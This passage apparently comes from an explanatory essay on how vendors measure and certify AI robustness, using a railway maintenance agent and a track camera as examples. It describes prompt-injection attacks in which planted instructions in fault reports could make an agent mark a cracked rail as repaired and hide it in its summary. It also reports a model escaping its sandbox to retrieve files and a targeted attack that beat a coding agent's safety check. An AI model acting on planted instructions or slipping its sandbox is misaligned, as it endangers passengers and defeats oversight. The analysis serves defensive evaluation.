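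Even so, attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that beat it also worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, so a vendor can't assume that an attack on a competitor's product won't work on its own. Successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The requirement to hide the attack is particularly relevant to the railway, because an agent might mark a cracked rail as repaired and then send its supervisor an ordinary summary of the day's reports.

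### What a published rate measures

Developers now publish such rates in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance within fifteen. The chance within fifteen attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most.

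This is real progress, but the figures depend on the test. The September card gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 4.8% within fifteen attempts, whereas The Decoder reported 2.0% from Opus 5's own card. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and changed some of the test settings.

The same card reports a harder test on coding tasks. Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. The "probes" in the table are Anthropic's detectors for planted instructions. All three models had extended reasoning switched on.

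| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but much worse here. A buyer who had seen only the first test would have chosen the wrong model for a setting like the second. The attacker didn't adapt to the new models, and an attacker that did might have broken more scenarios. But this attacker had practised on the test scenarios, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't do this and risk detection if they keep trying.

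An attack success rate of zero needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked about 60–80% of the time, on a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the firm's scenarios didn't include Rehberger's attack.

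A model's measured robustness depends on the type of attack. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the model, which are 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' reports, but marketing material would be more likely to quote the direct one.

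### Ten thousand attempts

A low rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q = 0.1%, the probability of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. After 10,000 attempts it is above 99.99%, since the probability that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000045. A simple program could submit 10,000 attempts in a year at about 27 a day. To keep the probability of any success below 1% over 10,000 attempts, the vendor would have to reduce q to about one in a million.

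Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which attackers tried to hijack while it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. If every attempt had had the same 17.8% chance, they would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. In the coding tests, repeated attempts also succeeded less often than independence would predict. If every attempt on Opus 5 with probes had had the same 0.39% chance, the attacker would have broken about 22 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke 11.

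The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others, so the successes cluster in them. Applying the formula to an average rate then overestimates how many scenarios will fail. The railway is still at risk, because an attacker who finds a weak scenario can return to it. He may also learn from his failures, which would improve his chances on later attempts. The calculation is therefore best used as a warning about small percentages. To estimate the actual risk, the railway needs results for each scenario after different numbers of attempts.

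### Guarantees for limited edits

Some guarantees are still possible for text if the attacker can change only a little of it. One method, called erase-and-check, starts with a filter that already recognises a particular message as an attack. Suppose an attacker disguises this message by adding up to 20 words at the end. The vendor runs the filter on the message as it arrived, then without its last word, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original message, which the filter recognises, so the disguise cannot work, whichever words the attacker adds.

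The filter needs to check far more versions when the added words can be anywhere in the report. If a report is 100 words long, including five scattered additions, the filter would have to check about 75 million versions to undo them. False alarms also become more common, since an innocent report fails if any shortened version of it looks suspicious.

The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that the filter would have missed anyway, or reworded versions of attacks it would have caught. An attacker who writes his own report from scratch can choose among billions of phrasings, so this certificate helps the railway about as little as the camera's certificate helped against a tarpaulin.

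### Statistical bounds

A vendor can instead give a statistical bound on the failure rate over a defined population of prompts. This method needs no measure of distance between texts and works for any system that accepts queries, but it requires a reliable way to recognise failures.

Levy and Perl recommend a method that also measures sensitivity to small random changes. It disturbs an input many times, records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these scores. The tail of that distribution gives the probability of a failure. But when the disturbances are random typing errors, language models' scores often don't follow a normal distribution, even after a mathematical correction, and the formal guarantee then doesn't hold. The estimates can still be accurate. In one exhaustive check, the method gave 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%.

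Levy and Perl suggest that a vendor in this position could switch to a different disturbance, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning, for which the scores usually do fit. The mathematics would then usually hold, but a certificate for synonyms doesn't cover the spelling mistakes that track workers make when they type reports on a phone in the rain. Counting failures in a random sample avoids the problem because it assumes nothing about the shape of the scores.

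Neither approach covers deliberate attack, which Levy and Perl explicitly exclude.

### Limiting what the agent may do

The most useful guarantees for an agent concern the software around the model. If the agent's account has no permission to mark a fault as repaired, no report can make it do so, however the attacker words it. An engineer can verify this by checking the code and access rights, without understanding the model's weights. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences like this that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what happens next.

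The railway's system might work in this way:

1. A language model with no other powers reads one report and fills in a form. It chooses the type of fault from a list of 20, the severity from a list of four and the location from a list of 500.
2. Ordinary software checks the form and discards anything that isn't on the lists.
3. Fixed rules, written by the railway's engineers, turn the form into an order or send it to a person.

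There are only 40,000 possible forms, so the engineers can run every one through the rules and check the resulting orders. The forms replace text, which varies endlessly, and the engineers could not test every possibility even for the camera's images.

This guarantee doesn't ensure that the form is accurate. A planted instruction could still make the model report a nonexistent severe crack, but the attacker could do the same by lying in plain English, as whoever was behind the Lancaster photograph in effect did. Because the model reads each report separately, the attacker also can't change how it reads other people's reports. If the engineers add a free-text box to the form and pass its contents to a second model, they reopen the route they had closed to planted instructions.

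Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. An agent that can only fill in forms will miss a report that fits none of the categories, and it cannot call a track worker to ask what he meant. Each capability the railway adds makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker something else to exploit.

Limits on a model's access can also fail, so a guarantee based on them depends on the code that enforces them. Anthropic reports that in one of thousands of trials during an outside evaluation, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and retrieved files from outside it. No attacker was involved, and the model was only trying to complete its task. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, and the evaluator has fixed the flaw.

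Filters and probes don't give this kind of guarantee, because they are also models and can misclassify inputs or actions. Anthropic uses one layer to inspect what comes into the agent and another to block dangerous actions, so an attack has to defeat both. In the coding test, the probes alone cut the number of broken scenarios for Fable 5.1 from 31 to 18. That is a worthwhile reduction, but 18 is still a lot, and Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not stop adaptive attacks.

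### What the railway could ask for

Demanding proof that nobody can hijack an agent would be unreasonable, and a vendor that offered such proof would deserve suspicion. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The railway can reasonably demand a complete list of the actions the agent can take, with a limit on each that software outside the model enforces. For example, the agent might open an inspection on its own but need a person's approval to close a line or mark a fault as repaired. The number of inspections it can open also needs a cap, or an attacker could send every crew in the region to check undamaged track. The approver should see the original report alongside the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent may write a falsely reassuring summary.

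For the risks that remain, the railway should ask for an attack test on the agent as it will run, with the same tools, permissions and safeguards. The testers should know how the defences work and be free to adapt their attacks to them. They should report the number of attempts and the success rate for each scenario, and somebody should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. The railway also needs the agent's failure rate on a random sample of real, honest reports, since most of its mistakes will probably not involve an attacker.

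Finally, the railway can limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts, but has a 9.5% chance in 100. Registering everyone who files a report would help, but it might also deter a passer-by who has just seen a broken rail. The railway could instead let anyone report and, once anonymous reports exceed a daily limit, send the rest to a person rather than the agent.

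## What is a PAC bound, and what does it say about a model?

A railway that tests a system on a sample of cases wants to know how the system will do on new cases. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound limits both the future failure rate and the chance that the sample was misleading. The idea goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), in which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what a machine can learn from random examples.

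One of Valiant's illustrations is an urn holding a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw enough marbles that the types drawn make up at least 99% of the urn. Rare types may never turn up, so the sample can be only approximately right. A freak draw could also produce the same common type every time, so the sample will only probably be approximately right. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to bring both the share of marbles whose types weren't drawn and the chance of a freak draw down to 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. But if every marble were of a different type, a small sample would reveal very little about the rest.

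Valiant used one number for both limits to keep the results simple, and noted that two would be more precise. Today's bounds use two: ε for the failure rate on future inputs, and δ for the chance that an unrepresentative sample doesn't reveal a higher rate. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the system may fail on up to one input in 1,000, and if it fails more often than that, there is at most a 5% chance that the sample won't show it.

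The term "PAC bound" covers two different calculations. A training-set bound uses the examples the model learned from, and a held-out bound uses examples that played no part in building it. Any rule that made vendors disclose "a PAC bound" would have to specify which, because for the same model one calculation might give a limit of 10,500% and the other 0.1%.

### Bounds from the training data

A model's error rate on its training examples usually understates its error rate on new ones, because the vendor chose the model for doing well on the training examples. If a million people each toss a fair coin 20 times, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them gets 20 heads by luck alone. A training-set bound has to allow for this selection.

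Let H be the set of all models that the training procedure could have produced, |H| the number of models in it, and m the number of independent training examples. The derivation takes three steps:

1. For a single model chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck of the sample. The probability that the observed error rate is lower than the true rate by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²).
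2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any model in H looks better than it is by t or more is at most |H| · e^(−2mt²).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin.

With probability at least 1−δ, every model in H therefore satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

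The bound holds for every model at once, so it holds for whichever one the vendor picked. But H is enormous for a modern network. A billion parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, can take 2^(32 billion) combinations of values, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22 billion. With a million examples, the added term is √(22 billion / 2 million), or about 105. The bound then puts the error rate at no more than about 10,500%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100% anyway. It would take about 1.1 trillion examples to bring the added term down to 0.1.

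A vacuous bound isn't evidence that a model is bad. The calculation has to cover every model in H, including those that memorise the training examples and fail on everything else, and it doesn't account for how rarely training produces one.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives the formula above by splitting the error chance δ equally among all the models in H. An engineer can also split δ unequally, as long as they fix the shares before anyone looks at the data. If model h gets a share P(h) of δ, then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in its bound. The engineer can therefore tighten the bound for models with short descriptions by giving them the largest shares. A model that a fixed program can rebuild from a file of C bits gets a share of roughly 2^(−C), so its ln(1/P(h)) term is about 0.69 × C, however many parameters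 it has.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this from single models to probability distributions over models. The engineer fixes one distribution before seeing the data, and training produces another. The penalty measures how much the second differs from the first. If the second distribution puts all its weight on one model, the penalty is again ln(1/P(h)). *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with a non-vacuous bound of this kind in 2017, for a three-layer network that recognized handwritten digits.

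Compressing a whole language model far enough usually ruins it, so the newest work compresses only the changes made by further training. The vendor starts with a model that existed before the data, trains it further, and counts only the bits needed to record the difference. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) did this in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* with models that label other models' answers as safe or unsafe. In their smallest setting, the change to a model with 8 billion parameters took 80 bits, plus a few for bookkeeping. In the simple formula, with δ = 0.05, 80 bits add about 0.01 to the error rate for their largest dataset (300,000 examples) and 0.19 for their smallest (792).

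### The newest bounds for language models

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, they used a similar method to bound the share of problems that the model solves in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

Most earlier bounds concern how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual measure, called the loss, is the number of bits needed to encode the true next token using the model's predictions, so lower is better. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) bounds this loss for Meta's LLaMA2 models after compressing each parameter to about 2 bits. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize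 Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token.

| Source | Quantity bounded | Bound | For comparison | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Wrong safety verdicts, five models | At most 17–23% | 16–21% in tests | New cases like those in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset |
| Zhu and colleagues | Problems solved | Within 6–11% of measured accuracy | 9–51% above the original model | New problems like the training problems |
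| Finzi and colleagues | Next-token loss, typical model | About 5.5 bits | 15.6 bits for guessing | Passages in the training text |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Next-token loss, LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 bits | 14.97 bits for guessing | Passages in a 1.2-trillion-token dataset |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Next-token loss, LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 bits | 14.97 bits for guessing | The same passages |

Some other recent bounds are only slightly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for the small language model GPT-2, compared with 15.62 bits for guessing.

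The bounds on next-token loss would be almost useless to the railway. They cover only passages already in the data, and limit how badly the model would do if those passages continued differently. Finzi and colleagues accept that a bound on the quality of what a model writes may be more relevant. Even a tight bound on next-token loss would not rule out an agent sending a crew to the wrong bridge.

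The bounds on verdicts and solved problems are a poor way to compare products, even though they concern things a buyer cares about. Lamb and colleagues also trained their judges with LoRA, a standard method of further training that records a larger change. On BeaverTails, these judges made mistakes 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points less often, but their bound was 100% because recording the changes took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The largest LLaMA2 model also predicts text better than the smallest but has a worse bound because it is bigger. A buyer who ranked vendors by their training-set bounds would penalise those with the more accurate models.

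The bound may also apply to a different model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* notes that bounds of this type hold for the compressed model and not necessarily for the original. The starting model must also be independent of the examples. If its developer had already trained it on BeaverTails, counting only the later changes would leave out part of what it learned from the data.

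### Bounds from fresh tests

A held-out bound avoids all this by examining one finished model on examples that had no influence on it. Suppose that the model's true failure rate is above ε. It then passes a random trial with probability below 1−ε, and passes n independent trials with probability below (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The examiner wants such a model to have at most a δ chance of passing every trial. Setting e^(−εn) ≤ δ and rearranging gives

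n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

If the model completes that many trials without a failure, the examiner can claim a failure rate of at most ε. The formula doesn't include the size of the model, so a billion-parameter network needs no more trials than a small one. The formula is closely related to training-set bounds. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the bound for a model with no training errors as 1 − exp(−(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m). A fresh test involves a single model fixed in advance, so |H| is 1 and the huge ln|H| term becomes zero.

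The table shows how many failure-free trials each claim needs.

| Failure rate claimed (ε) | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 | 691 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 6,908 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 6.9 billion |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9%, by cutting δ from 5% to 0.1%, little more than doubles the number of trials, whereas every tenfold cut in ε requires ten times as many. A modest test can support an error rate of 1 in 1,000. For 1 in a billion, a figure familiar from aviation safety, the camera would have to label about 3.8 years of continuous video, at 25 frames a second, without a mistake. Even that is an underestimate, because the frames aren't separate trials.

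### When the test finds failures

Most tests turn up some failures. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a simple bound for n trials:

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

It works for any score between 0 and 1, but it is wasteful when failures are rare. The Clopper–Pearson limit is exact for counts of failures. If the test produced k failures, the limit is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer would be exactly δ:

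Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · pʲ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. There is no neat formula for p, but *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) notes that computers now solve such equations easily. With 3,000 trials and δ = 0.05, the two methods give very different limits:

| Failures in 3,000 trials | Observed rate | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
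|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 2.4% | 0.35% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.35% |

A single failure raises the Clopper–Pearson limit by more than half. The examiner would have needed about 4,700 trials to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 despite one failure. The examiner has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because someone who keeps adding trials until the figure looks acceptable has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad system.

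For the railway's camera, the hard part is collecting enough frames that show obstacles. If one frame in 10,000 shows an obstacle, as the earlier example assumed, a random sample would need about 30 million frames to include 3,000 with obstacles. Sampling frames with and without obstacles separately, and calculating a limit for each group, would be far easier.

One advantage of training-set bounds is that they don't use up any labelled data. Lamb and colleagues stress this because labelled safety examples are often scarce. But in their own comparison, held-out bounds were tighter once about 10% of the examples were set aside on the two smallest datasets, and about 1% on a dataset of 29,000. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound were about equally tight. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) also describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates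 from a separate test set. PAC-Bayes can help explain why large models generalise at all, but a buyer who can collect a few thousand fresh cases should use those instead.

### Four assumptions

The formulas for a held-out bound are simple because they assume so much.

The trials have to be independent. At 25 frames a second, 3,000 frames amount to two minutes of video, perhaps of one stretch of track in one kind of weather, but the formula would still give a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. For a claim about missed obstacles, it is safer to count each obstacle as one trial, however many frames it appears in. Even then, the trials might not be independent, because fog could make the model miss all of a hundred obstacles filmed on the same morning.

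The test cases also have to come from the same distribution as the cases the model handles in use. Testing a model on data from July, for example, gives little information about how it performs in snow. Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds fail if the problems change, unless somebody labels a sample of the new ones. With such a sample, the bound has a Hoeffding term but no penalty for the model's size, so the vendor is again using a held-out bound.

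The model must stay fixed. For Lamb and colleagues, so must the settings and standing instructions of the model that the judge monitors, because changing them changes the answers the judge has to assess. If the agent's vendor replaces the underlying language model every few months, each version needs its own test.

Finally, the bound requires that nobody used the test cases to tune the model. Choosing the best of K finished versions on the same test set is a minor violation, and replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ) corrects for it. With 100 versions, claiming a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 then takes about 7,600 failure-free trials instead of 3,000. But if engineers look at the failures, fix them and run the same test again, there is no fixed list of versions to count, so this correction no longer applies. Selective reporting also undermines the guarantee. A system that fails slightly too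 often has nearly a 5% chance of passing a properly run test with δ = 0.05. If its vendor runs 20 such tests on fresh samples, the chance of passing at least one is about 64%, and the vendor could show the buyer only that one.

The examiner also has to recognise failures, and may have to rely on an automated judge to find them in an agent's written answers. The best judge that Lamb and colleagues certified on BeaverTails was wrong about 16% of the time. A judge with that error rate can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on its own.

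### Learning when inputs are under attack

The bounds so far apply to inputs that arrive at random. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) examines what a machine can learn if an attacker may alter each input before it reaches the model. The paper defines the robust risk as the probability that at least one permitted change to a random input produces a wrong answer. For the camera, the permitted changes might be all changes within radius r.

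In ordinary PAC learning, whether a class of models is learnable depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination. This measures how flexible the class is. If the VC dimension is finite, a vendor with enough data can safely pick the model with the fewest training errors. Montasser and colleagues proved that this can fail when there is an attacker, even for a class with a VC dimension of at most 1, which is about as inflexible as a useful class can be. In the class they constructed, no method that picks a model from the class can be relied on to find a robust one, however much data it has, even if the class contains a model that no permitted attack can fool.

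The construction uses a group of classifiers that all label a certain set of images correctly. Each has weak spots right beside a different selection of those images, and every possible selection occurs. Knowing that a classifier resists attack on some of the images therefore doesn't help predict whether it resists attack on the others. Montasser and colleagues also found that robust learning can succeed if the learning method may produce a model from outside the class, but the number of examples it needs sometimes grows exponentially with the VC dimension. They cite a less extreme example from Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in which ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples but robust learning needs more as the number of values in each input rises.

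These are worst cases, so a vendor of railway cameras may not have the same problem. But Schmidt and colleagues also observed in practice that robustness to attack can carry over to new images much less well than ordinary accuracy does. A vendor's robustness figures on its own training images are therefore weak evidence of how robust its model will be on new ones.

A held-out bound still works for robust risk if the examiner can determine, for each sampled frame, whether any permitted change would cause an error. A verifier can do this by proving the frame safe, and the examiner counts every frame without a proof as a failure. For example, one of the certified networks in the 2026 competition report was both correct and certified on 66.0% of 10,000 test images. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, the true rate for new images from the same source is at least 64.8%, provided that nobody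 tuned the network on those test images. A red team can't replace the verifier here, because it may miss attacks.

The maintenance agent's attacker writes the whole report, so the permitted changes include replacing it with any other possible report. If even one text can hijack the agent, its robust risk is 100%, no matter how rarely it makes mistakes with honest reports.

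## Would a duty to disclose PAC bounds work?

A law could require every vendor to publish a PAC bound for its product, stating that "the failure rate is at most ε, with error chance δ". The best argument for this duty is that a test can refute a numerical claim, whereas no result could disprove a claim that the camera's classifier is "highly robust in foreseeable conditions". If the vendor states that the classifier misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000, the railway can collect 3,000 fresh cases and count the misses. A classifier with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would miss about three of them, and it would miss ten or more in only about one in 900 such tests.

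Buyers can also use the numbers to compare vendors, provided that the vendors all measured the same thing. But a bound depends on the size of the test as well as the quality of the product. A vendor that tested 300 cases without a failure can claim an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate, while a vendor with 5 failures in 3,000 cases can claim 0.35%, even though the first product might be better. A disclosure duty should therefore cover the raw counts as well as the bound.

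### An authority sets the limit

Levy and Perl have developed the idea in detail. They object that AI laws require acceptable risk without defining it as a number, and they propose a two-stage process for doing so. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate ε and the disturbances the system must withstand, such as a range of glare or sensor noise. Levy and Perl regard this as a value judgement that engineers cannot make alone, and compare it to a speed limit, which allows some accidents in return for mobility. An examiner then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than ε. The examiner only needs to send inputs and read outputs, so the vendor can keep its weights secret.

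The case study is a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. The maximum allowed failure rate, ε, is borrowed from aviation, at one failure in a billion operating hours, and divided among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The examiner multiplies the failure rate under each hazard by the share of driving time in which it occurs, and the sum of the products must not exceed ε. Suppose glare occurs 10% of the time and causes failures at a rate of 0.2%, a scratched lens 2% of the time at 1%, and noise all the time at 0.02%. Each contributes 0.02%, so the total is 0.06%. Comparing the contributions is a good way to find out which hazard the engineers should work on.

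However, Levy and Perl report no measurements from a braking system, so the case study doesn't show that one could pass. It also sets a target per hour but measures failures per image. An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames, so if a single bad frame could cause a failure, the permitted rate would be about one bad frame in 90 trillion.

### What RoMA and gRoMA measure

The second stage uses two existing tools. One of them, RoMA, applies the normal-curve method introduced earlier to a single input. In *RoMA*, Levy and Katz (2021) illustrate it with 10,000 randomly disturbed copies of one image, each within r = 0.04. For each copy, they recorded the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong label. These scores averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points, and followed a normal distribution. They counted a score as a failure only if it exceeded 60%, which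 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, about 4% of cases lie beyond that point.

They use the curve because failures are often too rare to count directly. But fewer than 13% of the 10,000 images in their main test set produced normally distributed scores. A mathematical transformation made most of the others usable, and the tool returned a result for 82% of queries in one experiment and 90% in another. An authority would have to count the remaining images as failures, or vendors would benefit from every image the tool couldn't handle.

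The curve is least reliable in the far tail, which is the part a safety claim depends on. On a normal curve, a failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 1,000 scores is typically just over three above it. The scores can therefore pass a test for normality without providing any evidence about the tail near that threshold.

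gRoMA averages RoMA's results over many images of one category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried it on 100 images from each of ten categories and obtained robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%. They allowed an error of five percentage points, which is 50 million times the braking target. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to show that a larger error was very unlikely, but to do so they estimated the range of possible scores from the scores themselves. The inequality requires a range known in advance. If the examiner knows only that each score lies between 0 and 1, 100 images can't bring the limit on the chance of overstating the average by five points below 61%. About 600 images would bring it down to 5%.

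Levy and Perl point out that a vendor can use the inequality to calculate the required sample size beforehand. For a margin of one in a billion with δ = 0.01, and scores between 0 and 1, the vendor would need about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take a camera nearly three billion years to record.

They also cite a comparison with exact counting, and describe RoMA as accurate to within 1% on networks such as those of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The original experiment supports a weaker claim. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, gave the exact method 24 hours per network. It finished on six small artificial networks but on none of the five ACAS Xu networks, so there were no true values for checking RoMA's estimates on ACAS Xu. On the six that finished, RoMA came within about one percentage point, and its two largest errors overstated robustness.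 Those six networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs, so an error of one point matters little for them, but it is ten million times the braking target.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method assumes normally distributed scores, excludes malicious attacks and may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also describe both tools as academic methods that industry has not yet adopted. These limits don't undermine the first stage. An authority could fix ε and the operational domain, and an examiner could count failures and calculate the Clopper–Pearson limit. This could feasibly show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but not one in a billion.

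### Adding an attacker to the test

*PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) replaces random disturbances with an attack program. It runs the program on a sample of images and counts how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. A vendor could make its product look more robust by choosing weak settings for the attack, such as a poor step size. PROSAC therefore passes a classifier only if it would pass under the most effective settings. Trying every setting would take too long, so a search algorithm looks for them, and the pass mark is stricter to allow for the search's errors. With 1,000 images, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a classifier can pass with at most about 80 successful attacks.

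The result depends heavily on the attack. The image classifier ResNet-50 passed at a Euclidean radius of 0.16 against a program that could only send it queries, but failed at 0.026 against one that used its weights. A vendor that disclosed only the first result would mislead the buyer without saying anything false. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the published version of the same work, test other attack programs, but no list can include attacks that have not been written yet.

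*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses one sample to derive many guarantees. For each sampled image, a tool measures the distance, meaning how much the image can be altered before its label changes, and the examiner records it along with the classifier's confidence. The radius for a new image is the smallest distance found among sampled images with at least the same confidence. In the paper's strictest setting, with δ = 0.01, fewer than 1% of images at or above a given confidence should have a smaller distance.

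This could be useful on a train, because each frame would get its own radius without extra computation. But the strictest setting needs 989,534 images, about 21 times as many as a single claim with the same ε and δ. That number doesn't depend on the size of the network, and the largest network Blohm and colleagues tested had about 9.5 million parameters. The guarantees failed on separate test data in 19 of 230 trials, when two or three failures would have been unsurprising with δ = 0.01. Blohm and colleagues suspect that many of the failures occurred because they made their sample by adding noise to existing images instead of collecting new ones.

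The measured distance also depends on the tool. If the tool is an attack program, a better attack may find a shorter distance. A verifier avoids this problem but takes longer, and when the team used one, it settled for 31,635 images and a limit of 5%.

Another method greatly reduces the computation needed for certificates by accepting a known proportion of false ones. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) starts from randomized smoothing, which in its set-up runs the network 2,000 times per image. The method first calculates full certificates for a few hundred images and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then approves a new image if the network's confidence in a single noisy run exceeds that threshold. Predicting the label still takes 50 runs, so the total is 51. On ImageNet photographs at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, smoothing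 certified 70% of images and the faster method approved 56%. At a radius of 0.5, smoothing certified 55% and the faster method approved 29%.

For the track camera, this would reduce the work from 50,000 runs a second to 1,275. But the guarantee is an average over many inputs, of which at most 5% should be approved after an attacker has changed their label. Frames with obstacles are so rare that all of them could be falsely approved with little effect on the average. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that the error can exceed the limit in rare classes, and recommend the method for uses that can tolerate some error, such as auditing large datasets. An authority that accepted such a certificate for a safety system would need a separate limit for frames with obstacles.

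### Gaming the number

If a law required every vendor to disclose a PAC bound, a vendor under commercial pressure would look for the cheapest way to produce a good one.

The easiest way for a vendor to get a better bound is to choose easy test cases. If fog covers 2% of journeys and the vendor leaves it out, a classifier that fails 1 time in 1,000 in the test could have a real failure rate of 2.1%, since it might fail whenever it is foggy. Small differences between the test and service can weaken conditional claims even more. By a theorem of Blohm and colleagues, their 1% limit rises to 12% if some kind of image may be 0.1 percentage points more common in service than in the test. To prevent this, the authority, or a buyer with good records, should specify the mixture of weather, speeds, places and obstacles. Levy and Perl leave a loophole by letting the examiner narrow the set of disturbances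 until the scores are normally distributed, as long as the certificate flags what it omits. An authority should treat the omitted part as failed unless somebody tests it another way. It has no remedy for conditions that nobody has thought to record.

A vendor can also define failure narrowly. RoMA's example ignores wrong labels with a confidence of 60% or less. gRoMA and PROSAC both ignore images that the classifier gets wrong before anyone disturbs them. The network in the gRoMA experiment misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images, yet scored above 99.5% for robustness in every category. Researchers have good reasons to separate robustness from accuracy, but the distinction doesn't matter to a passenger. For the camera, the authority can define a failure as any obstacle the system doesn't report in time for the train to brake.

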